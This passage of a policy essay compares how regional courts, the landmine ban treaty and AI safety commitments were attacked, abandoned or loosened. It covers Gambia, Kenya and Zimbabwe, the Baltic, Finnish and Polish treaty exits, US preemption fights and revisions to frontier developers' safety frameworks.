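| | West Africa | East Africa | Southern Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker | The Gambia | Kenya | Zimbabwe |
| Ruling that provoked it | Abuse of a detained journalist, 2008 | Choice of members for a regional assembly, 2006 | Seizure of farms, 2008 |
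| Main demands | Six limits on the court, mostly on human rights cases | Abolition of the court, removal of two judges | A finding that the tribunal and its rulings were invalid |
| Time from ruling to joint decision | 16 months | 17 days | 45 months |
| Changes the attacker won | None | An appeals division, a two-month limit for filing cases, new grounds for removing judges | An end to individual complaints |
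| Did it obey the ruling? | No | Yes | Mostly not |

The Gambia's proposals looked routine. One would have made victims go through their own country's courts first. Most international human rights courts require this, but in the Gambia the president controlled the judges. Officials at the West African community's secretariat warned human rights lawyers about the proposals. Eleven organizations publicly explained what the proposals would do, and two groups asked the court for an emergency order against them. A committee of legal experts advised against the changes, and the region's justice ministers agreed.

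Kenya moved much faster. The East African court had blocked Kenya's nominees to the regional assembly because the government had divided the seats among political parties instead of holding a proper election. When Uganda and Tanzania refused to abolish the court, Kenya accused the two Kenyan judges of corruption and asked them to step aside. That failed too, and the government had to apologize to one of them. Meanwhile, Kenya's attorney general drafted treaty amendments and chaired the meeting that finalized them. The three countries adopted the amendments on successive days, and their presidents endorsed them on the sidelines of an unrelated meeting.

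The East African judges later held that the governments should have consulted the public, but let the amendments stand. The court still hears human rights cases, though governments have used the two-month limit to defeat some credible complaints. Kenya obeyed the original ruling because its neighbors refused to help it avoid doing so.

The last row of the table shows why a court shouldn't be judged only by whether it survives. The West African court survived unharmed, but the Gambia kept ignoring its judgments.

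### Why the outcomes differed

Alter and colleagues argue that the consensus rule normally protects a court, since a single government can block an attack. An attacker therefore has to bypass the usual procedures. The outcome then depends on whether officials follow those procedures and whether the court's supporters learn of the plan in time.

West African officials gave advance notice of meetings and let advocates attend. In East Africa, the lawyers' association was well funded and had an office in the same city as the court, but the secretariat apparently did not consult it. The SADC lawyers' association was poorer and kept its distance from the secretariat. The association, the secretariat and the tribunal were based in three different countries. Foreign-funded groups did much of the work of defending the tribunal, which let Mugabe dismiss them as fronts for the West. East Africa's regional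 parliament also helped, having supported the court there from the start.

Differences in power could also explain the outcomes. The Gambia is tiny and had few regional allies, while Kenya is East Africa's largest economy and Mugabe was a hero of the struggle against white rule. Alter and colleagues reply that other West African governments had their own reasons to weaken the court. Nigeria, the most powerful, faced many pending cases. The Gambia's proposals were also the mildest of the three, so its neighbors would have given up little by accepting them.

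This is a reasonable reply, but three cases cannot settle the matter. The weakest attacker also faced the most cooperative officials and the best-connected advocates, so any of these three factors could explain its defeat. The East African case is more informative because the organized lawyers there failed to stop the amendments. Their failure suggests that advocates need notice and access as well as money.

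The rules on judges' terms probably mattered more than the comparison suggests. Judges on the West African court stay in office until their successors arrive, and the court kept working through a delay of several years in appointments. SADC's protocol did not cover what happens when a term ends and no one fills the post. The consensus rule that protected the tribunal's powers also applied to appointments, so Zimbabwe could deprive it of judges by withholding consent. Alter and colleagues doubt that a better rule would have saved a tribunal that had taken on an issue as explosive as white-owned land, but such a rule would at least have forced Zimbabwe to win an open vote.

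It also matters for their advice to defenders of courts, which is to insist on procedure and slow things down. Delay favors whichever side gets what it wants when nobody acts. It kept Latvia in the Istanbul Convention because the country remained a member until parliament decided otherwise, but in southern Africa every postponement brought the tribunal closer to having no judges.

### Spotting redefinition and a disabled enforcer

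Redefinition suits people who want to escape a norm that is too respected to attack. They keep the norm's name but narrow its definition so that it no longer covers their conduct. This is easiest when the people who interpret the norm work for the organization that wants the exception, as the Justice Department's lawyers did. An observable sign of redefinition is a narrower definition that appears just before the conduct it permits. For example, the memo that redefined torture and the memo that approved waterboarding have the same date.

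In the American case, outsiders could not compare the dates until both memos had become public, years after the interrogations. They could check AI developers sooner, because California makes large developers publish a changed safety framework within thirty days. A reader could then see whether a company loosened its definition of a dangerous ability shortly before releasing a model whose abilities met the old one. One such change would prove little, because developers also revise their tests when they learn something new, but repeated changes that always allowed the next release would be much harder to explain innocently.

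Opponents can disable an enforcer without changing the rule's text by withholding staff, money or appointments. This attracts less attention than repeal and may not need a vote. The sign is a post that stays empty past its deadline, especially when vacancies bring the body close to the minimum membership it needs to act. SADC's protocol gave governments three months to fill a vacancy on the tribunal. By the end of 2010, anyone could have seen from the number of judges that it was no longer a working court, whatever official statements called it.

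New offices are often short of staff for innocent reasons, so whether staffing grows or shrinks matters more than its current size. New York's AI oversight office, for example, is small because it is just starting. For the government AI safety institutes that have taken new names and narrower missions, the number of evaluators they employ and the number of unreleased models they test would be more informative than the name.

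## Leaving a treaty under military threat: the landmine ban

Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland left the treaty that bans anti-personnel landmines. They openly abandoned the norm, unlike the American lawyers who redefined torture while claiming to respect the ban on it. They told the United Nations that Russia had become too dangerous for them to go without the weapon, and some praised the treaty as they left.

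### How campaigners and smaller states won the ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or farmer, steps on it or touches it. The 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons set some limits on mines, but they had many loopholes. Humanitarian groups formed the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992 to demand a complete ban. Erickson's *Changing History?* describes how the groups publicized victims' stories, recruited celebrities and gathered evidence that mines kill civilians long after a war. They also found retired military leaders who argued that mines were unreliable and had little strategic value.

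A 1996 conference on the older convention could not reach consensus on a ban, so Canada started separate negotiations. That October its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged other countries to complete a treaty by December 1997 and sign it in Ottawa, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Canada worked with a core group of smaller states, the campaigners and the Red Cross. They did not need their opponents' consent, so they did not have to weaken the text. The United States joined the final talks in Oslo in September 1997, but the other governments overwhelmingly rejected its amendments, according to the Arms Control Association. In December, 122 countries signed the Ottawa Convention.

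Members of the landmine ban promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, acquire, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their mined land within ten, and they cannot opt out of any provision. The ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines or explosives that a soldier sets off remotely.

Russia, China and the United States never joined the treaty. For years this seemed to matter little, because many countries outside the treaty generally complied with it anyway. Finland and Poland joined as late as 2012, even though Russia had not. Then Russia laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine, and its neighbors had given up a weapon that their most likely attacker was using.

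### The five exits

The full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 did not immediately turn Russia's neighbors against the ban. That October, twenty members of Estonia's parliament proposed leaving, but the defense ministry saw no need for mines and parliament rejected the bill. The debate reopened in November 2024, when the United States approved sending mines to Ukraine and Finland's chief of defense called for a review. On March 18, 2025, the defense ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states jointly announced that their countries intended to leave. Finland followed two weeks later.

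The dates of joining, notice and exit in the table come from the United Nations' *Chapter XXVI*, its official record of the treaty.

| Country | Joined | Parliament votes to leave | Notice to the UN | Exit takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | May 2004 | June 4, 2025 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Latvia | July 2005 | April 16, 2025 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
| Lithuania | May 2003 | May 8, 2025 | June 27, 2025 | December 27, 2025 |
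| Finland | January 2012 | June 19, 2025 | July 10, 2025 | January 10, 2026 |
| Poland | December 2012 | June 25, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | February 20, 2026 |

Lithuania's parliament needed at least 85 votes to leave the treaty and got 107, with three abstentions and none against, according to Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Poland's lower house voted 413 to 15 to leave, as Bereziuk reported in *Poland to withdraw from the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention*. Requiring a large majority might have kept a closely divided parliament from leaving the Istanbul Convention, but it could not protect the landmine ban when almost no legislator voted to keep it.

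Lithuania had already left a similar treaty, the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Cluster munitions are bombs or shells that scatter many small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and then lie in the ground like mines. Lithuania gave notice in September 2024, again because of Russia, and on March 6, 2025, it became the first country to leave the convention. The joint announcement on landmines came twelve days later. Lithuania's example may have made it easier for its neighbors to leave the landmine treaty, but all of these countries were also reacting to the same war.

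### What the withdrawal clause requires

Article 20 lets any member leave the treaty. The government must notify the UN Secretary-General, the Security Council and every other member, and fully explain its reasons. The withdrawal takes effect six months later, unless the country is fighting a war at that point, in which case it stays in the treaty until the war is over.

The duty to give reasons forces a government to defend its decision in public, which the lawyers who wrote the secret torture memo avoided for almost two years. It also produces promises that others can quote later. In the notice that the United Nations circulated as *Lithuania* (2025), the country promised to fence and mark its minefields, record their locations and start clearing them as soon as fighting ends. But nobody rules on whether a government's reasons are good enough. Reasons are also easier to give when several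 countries leave together. The three Baltic states filed their notices on the same day, and all argued that mines, combined with other weapons, would strengthen their defenses.

A six-month wait gives opponents time to organize, but that helps only if there are enough of them. Turkey left the Istanbul Convention after about three months despite large protests, while in Latvia delay helped because parliament and the public were divided. The main parties in the countries leaving the landmine ban mostly agreed on leaving, and none of the five governments reversed its decision during the wait.

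The rule about war has the strongest effect because it stops members from leaving when they are most tempted to. But it also gives a country that fears attack a reason to leave early. If Russia had attacked Lithuania in November 2025, Lithuania would have had to fight the whole war without anti-personnel mines or break the treaty. A government that waits to see whether an invasion comes may lose its chance to leave. The three Baltic governments did not mention this in their notices, but they could see Ukraine in that position.

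Members' earlier compliance also makes the ban harder to reverse. Latvia finished destroying its stockpile in 2010, according to its withdrawal notice. Poland, which had declared 16,957 mines three years earlier, destroyed its last ones by April 2016, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Poland*. Leaving the treaty restored these countries' right to use mines, but they must now make or buy them. Kyiv Post's *Poland Exits Landmine Ban Treaty, Plans to Deploy Mines Along Eastern Border* reports that on the day Poland's exit took effect, its deputy defense minister said the country would acquire mines. Poland plans to manufacture them and may lay them along its eastern border.

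### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2005 and could not leave it during the war. In June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal, but the following month the government instead told the UN that it was suspending the treaty. Parliament approved the suspension with 299 votes, and it will last until Russia's aggression ends, according to Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention on the Prohibition of Anti-Personnel*. The law went from proposal to signature within days and without public consultation, as Human Rights Watch (2025) complained.

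The law relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the general rules for treaties. The article sometimes lets a country escape a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the drafters did not foresee. War is a poor example of such a change because the drafters of the landmine ban included a rule for members at war. The legal analysis in Practice Source's *Ukraine Symposium* explains that Ukraine also cannot claim that Russia broke the ban, because Russia never joined it.

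Ukraine's motive for suspending the landmine ban is easier to defend than its legal argument. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) attributes the decision to a wish for reciprocity, so that Ukraine would not be at a disadvantage against an enemy free to use mines.

The other members refused to accept the suspension. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia filed formal objections, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*. At their annual meeting in December 2025, the members declared that the treaty "does not allow the suspension of its operation" and that Ukraine must still obey it. Several of the objectors support Ukraine, so their protest is better evidence for the norm than criticism from Ukraine's enemies would have been. By Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's test, the norm was still working,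 because the members continued to treat the suspension as a breach.

Their objection has not made Ukraine comply. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's annual report, found in November 2026 that Ukraine had been using anti-personnel mines, according to ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). The five countries that left followed the treaty's procedure and are free to lay mines, but Ukraine is still a member and is breaking the ban. If other governments copied Ukraine, they could undo the war rule without anyone amending it, so the members had good reason to reject Ukraine's suspension despite their sympathy for it.

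### The security argument and the replies

Lithuania makes the fullest military case for leaving in its notice. It argues that mines would slow an invasion, deter an attacker and wear down the discipline of enemy troops. It adds that membership offers no protection from mines, since Russia used them extensively against Ukraine, a member. Poland argued in a statement on the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's website that "effective disarmament cannot be one-sided." It told the Security Council that staying would put it at a "grave disadvantage" because hostile countries could exploit its "legal and moral restraint," according to a letter published by the United Nations (2025).

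The humanitarian reply is that the case for the ban never depended on the enemy giving up mines too. A country defending itself lays most of its mines on its own land, so its own farmers and children will be among the victims, whatever the invader does. At least 58 states and territories still have mined land, some of it dating from the world wars, according to Global Issues' *UN urges adherence to mine ban treaty* (2026). MAG, a charity that clears mines, acknowledged the "legitimate fears" of Russia's neighbors but regretted their exits because mines harm people indiscriminately. Fences and maps would reduce the danger in peacetime but would help less once an army had fought its way across the minefield.

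Governments that fear occupation can answer that an invasion would kill more of their citizens than the mines would. This argument is reasonable if mines make an invasion much less likely or much less successful. But the retired officers who helped win the ban thought that mines added little, and Estonia's defense ministry saw no need for them eight months after the invasion of Ukraine began. Treaty members may still use anti-vehicle mines and remotely detonated explosives, so the dispute is over how much anti-personnel mines add to the defenses that the treaty allows.

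Anti-personnel mines probably add something to a defense. Armies lay them among anti-tank mines to stop enemy soldiers from clearing a path on foot. Global Rift reports that, according to Ukraine's foreign ministry, mass use of mines has given Russia "an asymmetric advantage," and the officers of the 1990s had not seen this war. But the Baltic notices assert the benefit without giving any measure of it. Latvia claimed that other weapons could not replace the mines and did not explain why. A published comparison of the same defensive line with and without them would help settle the question, though an army might reasonably keep that secret.

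The United States has long defended mines that destroy themselves within hours or days as a compromise. These would leave far less danger behind, but the treaty bans them too. A country that withdraws can choose between self-destructing mines and mines that last for decades, and that choice may matter more to civilians than the withdrawal itself.

### Was this backlash?

The exits meet only part of Alter and Zürn's definition of backlash. The five governments wanted to return to an earlier state in which they could use mines, and the subject was prominent in public debate. But they left through ordinary votes and the treaty's own exit procedure. They also wanted to free only themselves from the ban and did not campaign to abolish it.

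Their language was very different from that of the Istanbul Convention's opponents. Poland announced its exit "with deep regret" and called the treaty "a vital instrument of disarmament diplomacy." Estonia's notice, which the United Nations circulated (*Estonia*, 2025), described leaving as "limited and proportionate" and affirmed that the treaty's humanitarian aims were still relevant. Neither country accused a foreign elite of imposing the ban, although critics had complained since the 1990s that private campaign groups and their allies had bypassed the usual UN negotiations and interfered with governments' duty to defend their citizens.

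Legislators' votes are better evidence of motive than polite official letters, since a government that must explain itself to 160 others will choose its words carefully. Latvia's parliament approved leaving the landmine treaty by 66 to 14, and all the votes against came from two parties, For Stability and Latvia First, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Five months later, Latvia First proposed leaving the Istanbul Convention. The party may have had its own reasons for opposing the landmine exit, but the campaigns against "gender ideology" and for landmines clearly had different leaders.

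One sentence in Lithuania's notice calls anti-personnel mines "important tools for conventional warfare," which would be as true for Brazil or Spain as for Lithuania. Lithuania is thus disputing the validity of the ban, whereas Estonia's appeal to exceptional circumstances would leave the norm in place for countries that feel safer. The exits were mostly not backlash, but they were still a reversal. They may do more damage than an angry campaign that fails, because other governments can dismiss an attack on human rights as prejudice more easily than they can dismiss a democratic neighbor's fear of invasion.

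### Whether other members followed

By December 2026 the exits had not spread beyond countries on or near Russia's border. Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the treaty and objected to Ukraine's suspension. The threat alone therefore does not explain who left, though Norway's border is short and remote. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined, so membership fell only from 164 to 162. The two Pacific countries gave up little by joining, but Lebanon has fought repeated wars with Israel, which is not a member.

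Casualty counts are a poor measure of the exits' effects so far. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) links new use, production and acquisition of mines to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the most since 2020. Half of them occurred in Myanmar and Syria, and the first European exits took effect only four days before the year ended. Any harm from the exits would come later, from new minefields in Europe or from governments elsewhere that cite Poland when they start laying mines.

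### How often countries leave treaties

Withdrawal from treaties is uncommon but not extraordinary. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005) counted roughly 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,400 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. Most of those agreements have many members, so the chance that a particular country would leave a particular treaty in a given year was very small. *Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) found about 200 withdrawals from 493 international organizations since 1945, or around three a year. Countries were more likely to leave when their interests had diverged from those of other members and when other members had already left. Nationalism was not the main driver.

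The landmine treaty's record shows how such averages can mislead. No member left in the first twenty-six years, and then five left within eight weeks. If each of 165 members had a one in 1,000 chance of leaving each year and decided independently, the chance of five exits in the same year would be about one in a million. The five exits happened because the governments faced the same threat and consulted one another, so their decisions were not independent. Low base rates are therefore a decent guide for ordinary years, but a poor one for a year in which several members face the same shock.

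The five countries that left make up only 3 percent of the 167 that have ever joined. That figure understates the loss, because the ban matters most for countries that expect an invasion, and it lost a large share of them. Most of the remaining members have no powerful enemy at their border and give up little by renouncing mines.

### A ban that binds only some rivals

Canada and its partners got a strict ban by negotiating without the countries that objected to it. That was probably the right choice in 1997, since the alternative was another round of weak rules, and members have since destroyed more than 55 million mines. But it meant that the treaty's survival along Russia's border would depend on Russia, which had never agreed to the ban. Members there could accept Russia's absence while they thought an attack unlikely. Once they no longer thought so, their own restraint seemed to give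 Russia a military advantage, and arguments about the treaty's humanitarian value could not change that.

A reciprocal ban, allowing members to use mines against an enemy that used them first, might have kept all five countries in the treaty. It would also have allowed Ukraine to lay mines lawfully for years, and any government could have escaped the ban by accusing its enemy of using mines first. The drafters chose a rule without exceptions, so a member that felt threatened had to obey it, break it or leave.

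The countries leaving the ban are still bound by some rules. Lithuania confirmed in its withdrawal notice that it will still follow the older convention's protocol on mines, as amended in 1996, which restricts how armies may use them. Campaigners thought the protocol hopelessly weak, but countries that opposed a total ban could accept it, and it is now the main treaty limit on Lithuania's minefields. A strict norm that leaves out important rivals, such as an AI safety norm without Chinese developers or a leading American company, is safer when backed by a weaker rule that those rivals also accept.

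## How governments and companies have loosened AI safety commitments

Most AI safety commitments are much easier to leave than the treaty banning antipersonnel mines. Lithuania had to give six months' notice and explain its decision to the United Nations before it could lay mines again. A president can revoke an executive order in a day, and a company can publish a weaker safety framework at any time. Both have happened since January 2025.

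Organized backlash may explain some of these changes, but developers also loosen commitments that cost them sales, and governments loosen theirs for fear of falling behind China. Organizations can also drift, gradually relaxing a norm without anyone deciding to abandon it. Timing helps separate these causes, since opponents can't have caused a change that came before they organized. Drift is a poor explanation for a change that someone announced and defended.

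### The revoked executive order

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule for quarterly reports but never finished it, so the reporting system had barely begun operating.

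Hostility to the norm explains this repeal best. The Republican Party had promised it in its 2024 platform, saying that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, and Trump did not replace the reporting duty. Washington's alarm over the Chinese company DeepSeek came too late to be the cause, because DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order, though general worry about China may have played a part. Commercial pressure is a weak explanation, since filing a report is a very small burden for a frontier developer. But any president may revoke a predecessor's order, so Saffon and Benítez-Jiménez would probably call the method pushback.

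### Narrower institutes and softer summit texts

When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute in February 2025, it also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech." *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) reports that the government had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation. A few months after the British change, the United States renamed its own institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI's job includes guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

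Both institutes still do safety work. The British one tests how useful frontier models are for cyberattacks and for making biological or chemical weapons. CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and has also examined Chinese models, including DeepSeek's. The institutes' work has therefore changed less than their new names suggest, though the British one did drop a subject it had promised to study.

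Backlash is a plausible cause in the American case. Kraus describes a belief among some Republicans that "AI safety" is often a euphemism for left-wing social policy, and quotes Senator Ted Cruz's complaint about "so-called 'safety' standards." An institute without "safety" in its name was less exposed to this criticism. Britain's Labour government did not share the objection to the word, and more likely wanted economic growth and good relations with Washington.

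Governments also dropped safety from their joint statements. In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large democracies, asked developers in a code of conduct to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Kraus found that the word "safety" does not appear in the G7's 2025 statement on AI. The main dangers in that text are strain on power grids and some people missing out on the technology.

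The summits that began at Bletchley changed in the same way. After the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration in Paris, India hosted the next summit in February 2026 and called it the "AI Impact Summit." More than eighty countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration mostly about access and growth, with secure and trustworthy AI as one of seven themes. Companies promised to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. These promises are useful, but they did nothing to enforce the earlier promise, made in Seoul, to withhold dangerous models.

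Kraus considers the Trump administration the main influence on this shift, but shows that France changed course earlier. France had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models, but in late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them. In between, the French startup Mistral raised €105 million. Its co-founder Cédric O, a former digital minister, warned that compliance costs "could kill Mistral." Commercial ambition explains the French reversal better than the American election, which came a year later.

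Some commitments lapsed. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies pledged to protect elections from deceptive AI content. The pledge expired at the end of that year without anyone having to campaign against it, and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union delayed the AI Act's requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus moved the deadlines to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

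The EU AI Act came under strong commercial pressure. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause, and Kraus reports that Sweden's prime minister wanted one too. The Trump administration also lobbied against putting the Act into effect. A more mundane reason for the delay was that the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready.

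The EU's postponement of the high-risk duties looks like a dispute over applying the rules, and it mostly did not affect frontier developers. The AI Office gained its powers over the most advanced models on schedule in August 2026. If the EU postponed the high-risk duties again after the standards were finished, it could no longer cite missing standards as the reason.

### Preemption, from a moratorium to a trade

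In the United States, the longest fight has been over federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove that provision. Republicans tried again in November (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). That month Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

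When Congress still did not act, Trump signed an executive order on December 11 directing the attorney general to create a task force solely to fight state AI laws in court. States with "onerous" rules would also lose access to some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Alan Butler, EPIC's president, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

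Even so, the threat had some effect. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* reports that it influenced Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, although the Commerce Department missed its deadline for naming the "onerous" laws. In May 2026, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Colorado replaced its 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems with a weaker one based on notices. Federal pressure was not the only cause, because Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, had already come to support a federal moratorium. Sequeira's (2026) *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* reports that federal officials were still attacking the repealed law in July.

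Most states were less intimidated. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that they were increasingly regulating AI. By then the Illinois legislature had passed its audit bill.

In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The plan would also have shielded developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an alternative. Their draft offered supporters of AI safety something in return for preempting state laws.

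| Proposal | Effect on the states | National duties for developers | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget bill, May 2025 | No enforcement of most AI laws for ten years | None | Senate removed the provision |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Lawsuits and loss of some broadband money | None | In force, but cannot cancel a state law |
| House draft, June 2026 | No laws "specifically regulating" AI development for three years | Safety frameworks, incident reports and outside audits | Sponsors turned its frontier AI part into a separate bill |
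| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reporting | Similar duties, plus emergency orders to halt a model | Not passed |
| Trahan's version, November 2026 | Stricter state laws stand and weaker ones give way | Those of the FRONTIER Act | Under discussion |

The June draft divided supporters of AI safety. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet but harmful on balance because it preempted too much state law. He thinks existing state laws are easy to satisfy. xAI, for example, complies with California's by publishing a bare-bones framework. Illinois lets developers pay their own auditors and has no power to write detailed rules for them, so auditors may compete to be the least demanding. The draft would have let federal officials set minimum standards for frameworks and license the auditors.

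Critics of the draft focused less on those gains than on what states would lose. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn a floor into a ceiling. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized." Bullock would accept preemption that only replaced those three laws with federal equivalents. But no earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating," so nobody could be sure that courts would limit preemption to those three laws.

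The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, came closer to directly exchanging state rules for federal ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says that the bill's preemption is "aimed at" the three states' frontier laws. The bill would require large developers to pass a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also need a licensed auditor to continuously assess whether their safeguards are good enough.

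The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A first order could last 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require new findings. Defying an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation per day. No state can currently stop a release in this way. The FRONTIER Act would strengthen the norms on outside evaluation and pausing, the two weakest in American law, but it would also stop states from going further.

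As of early December 2026, no federal statute preempts the states' frontier AI laws. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A Senate draft would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, but it too would override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Bills not passed by early January will lapse, and Democrats will then control the House. Trahan's November version would suit Democrats better, though someone would have to decide which state laws count as stricter.

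Organized opposition explains the first two attempts fairly well. Both would have removed state rules without replacing them, and the industry had long campaigned for a single national standard. Developers have a legitimate complaint about following many different state laws, and officials often cited China, but neither concern requires a national standard that imposes no duties. The House bills of 2026 had a different origin. Trahan wrote that she was moved to act by Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April.

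### What companies changed in their own policies

Three leading developers have also weakened promises they once made voluntarily.

| Policy | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI principles | 2018: Google will not build weapons, or surveillance that breaks accepted norms | February 2025: no list of forbidden uses, but a promise of human oversight and respect for international law |
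| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023: no release of a model that is still "high" risk after safeguards | April 2025: release allowed with sufficient safeguards, and OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023: Anthropic will pause training if its safety measures can't keep up | February 2026: no firm promise to pause alone; Anthropic would consider delay if it led the race and saw a significant risk of catastrophe |

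Google justified dropping the list by citing a global competition for leadership in AI, which it said democracies should win. That reason may be sincere, but dropping the list also made it easier for Google to sell AI to armed forces, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

OpenAI's new clause is close to a published threshold in Granovetter's sense, since one careless rival could be enough to trigger it. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce any adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions slow a race to the bottom, but every competitor can also see from them that OpenAI's restraint depends partly on theirs.

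Anthropic's revision attracted the most attention because the company had built its reputation on caution. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it has promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. Its defenders can say that an honest policy is better than a promise the company would break under pressure. But a promise to pause is useful only when a company has something to lose by pausing, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as competition was increasing that potential loss.

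Competition best explains the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic, and it is the explanation both companies gave. Backlash may have contributed indirectly. Anthropic also complained that politics had turned toward growth and that federal safety rules had not arrived. A law binding every developer would have made its promise much easier to keep, so those who blocked such laws helped weaken a voluntary norm, though they may never have attacked it directly.

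### Gradual drift inside developers

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea of "normalization of deviance" to explain the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage looked more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer warned that cold weather could make the seals fail. NASA's managers wanted proof that the launch was unsafe, when they should have required proof of safety. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven astronauts.

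Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that frontier developers are vulnerable to the same process. Competition pushes them to release models quickly, and each release without a disaster makes the next one seem safer. Warnings from safety teams may never reach decision-makers. Outside overseers also come to rely on the companies' expertise, as American aviation regulators did when they let Boeing employees do much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX. All of this can happen without bad intentions, even at a company that completes every required safety check.

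The theory fits one part of Anthropic's revision well. The 2023 policy required Anthropic to have adequate safeguards before it could continue. Under the new policy, Anthropic will consider stopping only if someone shows that the danger is significant and that the company is ahead of its competitors. The burden of proof shifted in the same direction at NASA. But Anthropic's leaders made the change openly and explained why, whereas NASA's managers hardly noticed that their standard had changed.

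In a smaller change on May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security standard for more dangerous models, so that it no longer had to protect their weights against some employees who already had access to the relevant systems. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it placed under that standard. The torture memos followed the same pattern of narrowing a standard before applying it. Anthropic's change looks more like drift, but drift alone probably doesn't explain it, because the company placed Opus 4 under the standard for more dangerous models as a precaution, before establishing that the model needed it.

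Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters and acknowledge that such cases show how drift operates but not how often it ends in failure. Their argument gives a reason to look for drift but can't establish how much has occurred. Better evidence would come from internal records of how often safety teams objected to a release and whether managers needed less and less evidence to overrule them. For published changes like those in the table, competition remains the simpler explanation.

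### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic kept some limits on the use of its models even when the Pentagon, its largest potential customer, demanded their removal. In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. The terms ruled out using Anthropic's models for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Early in 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that suppliers allow any lawful use of their models, and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree.

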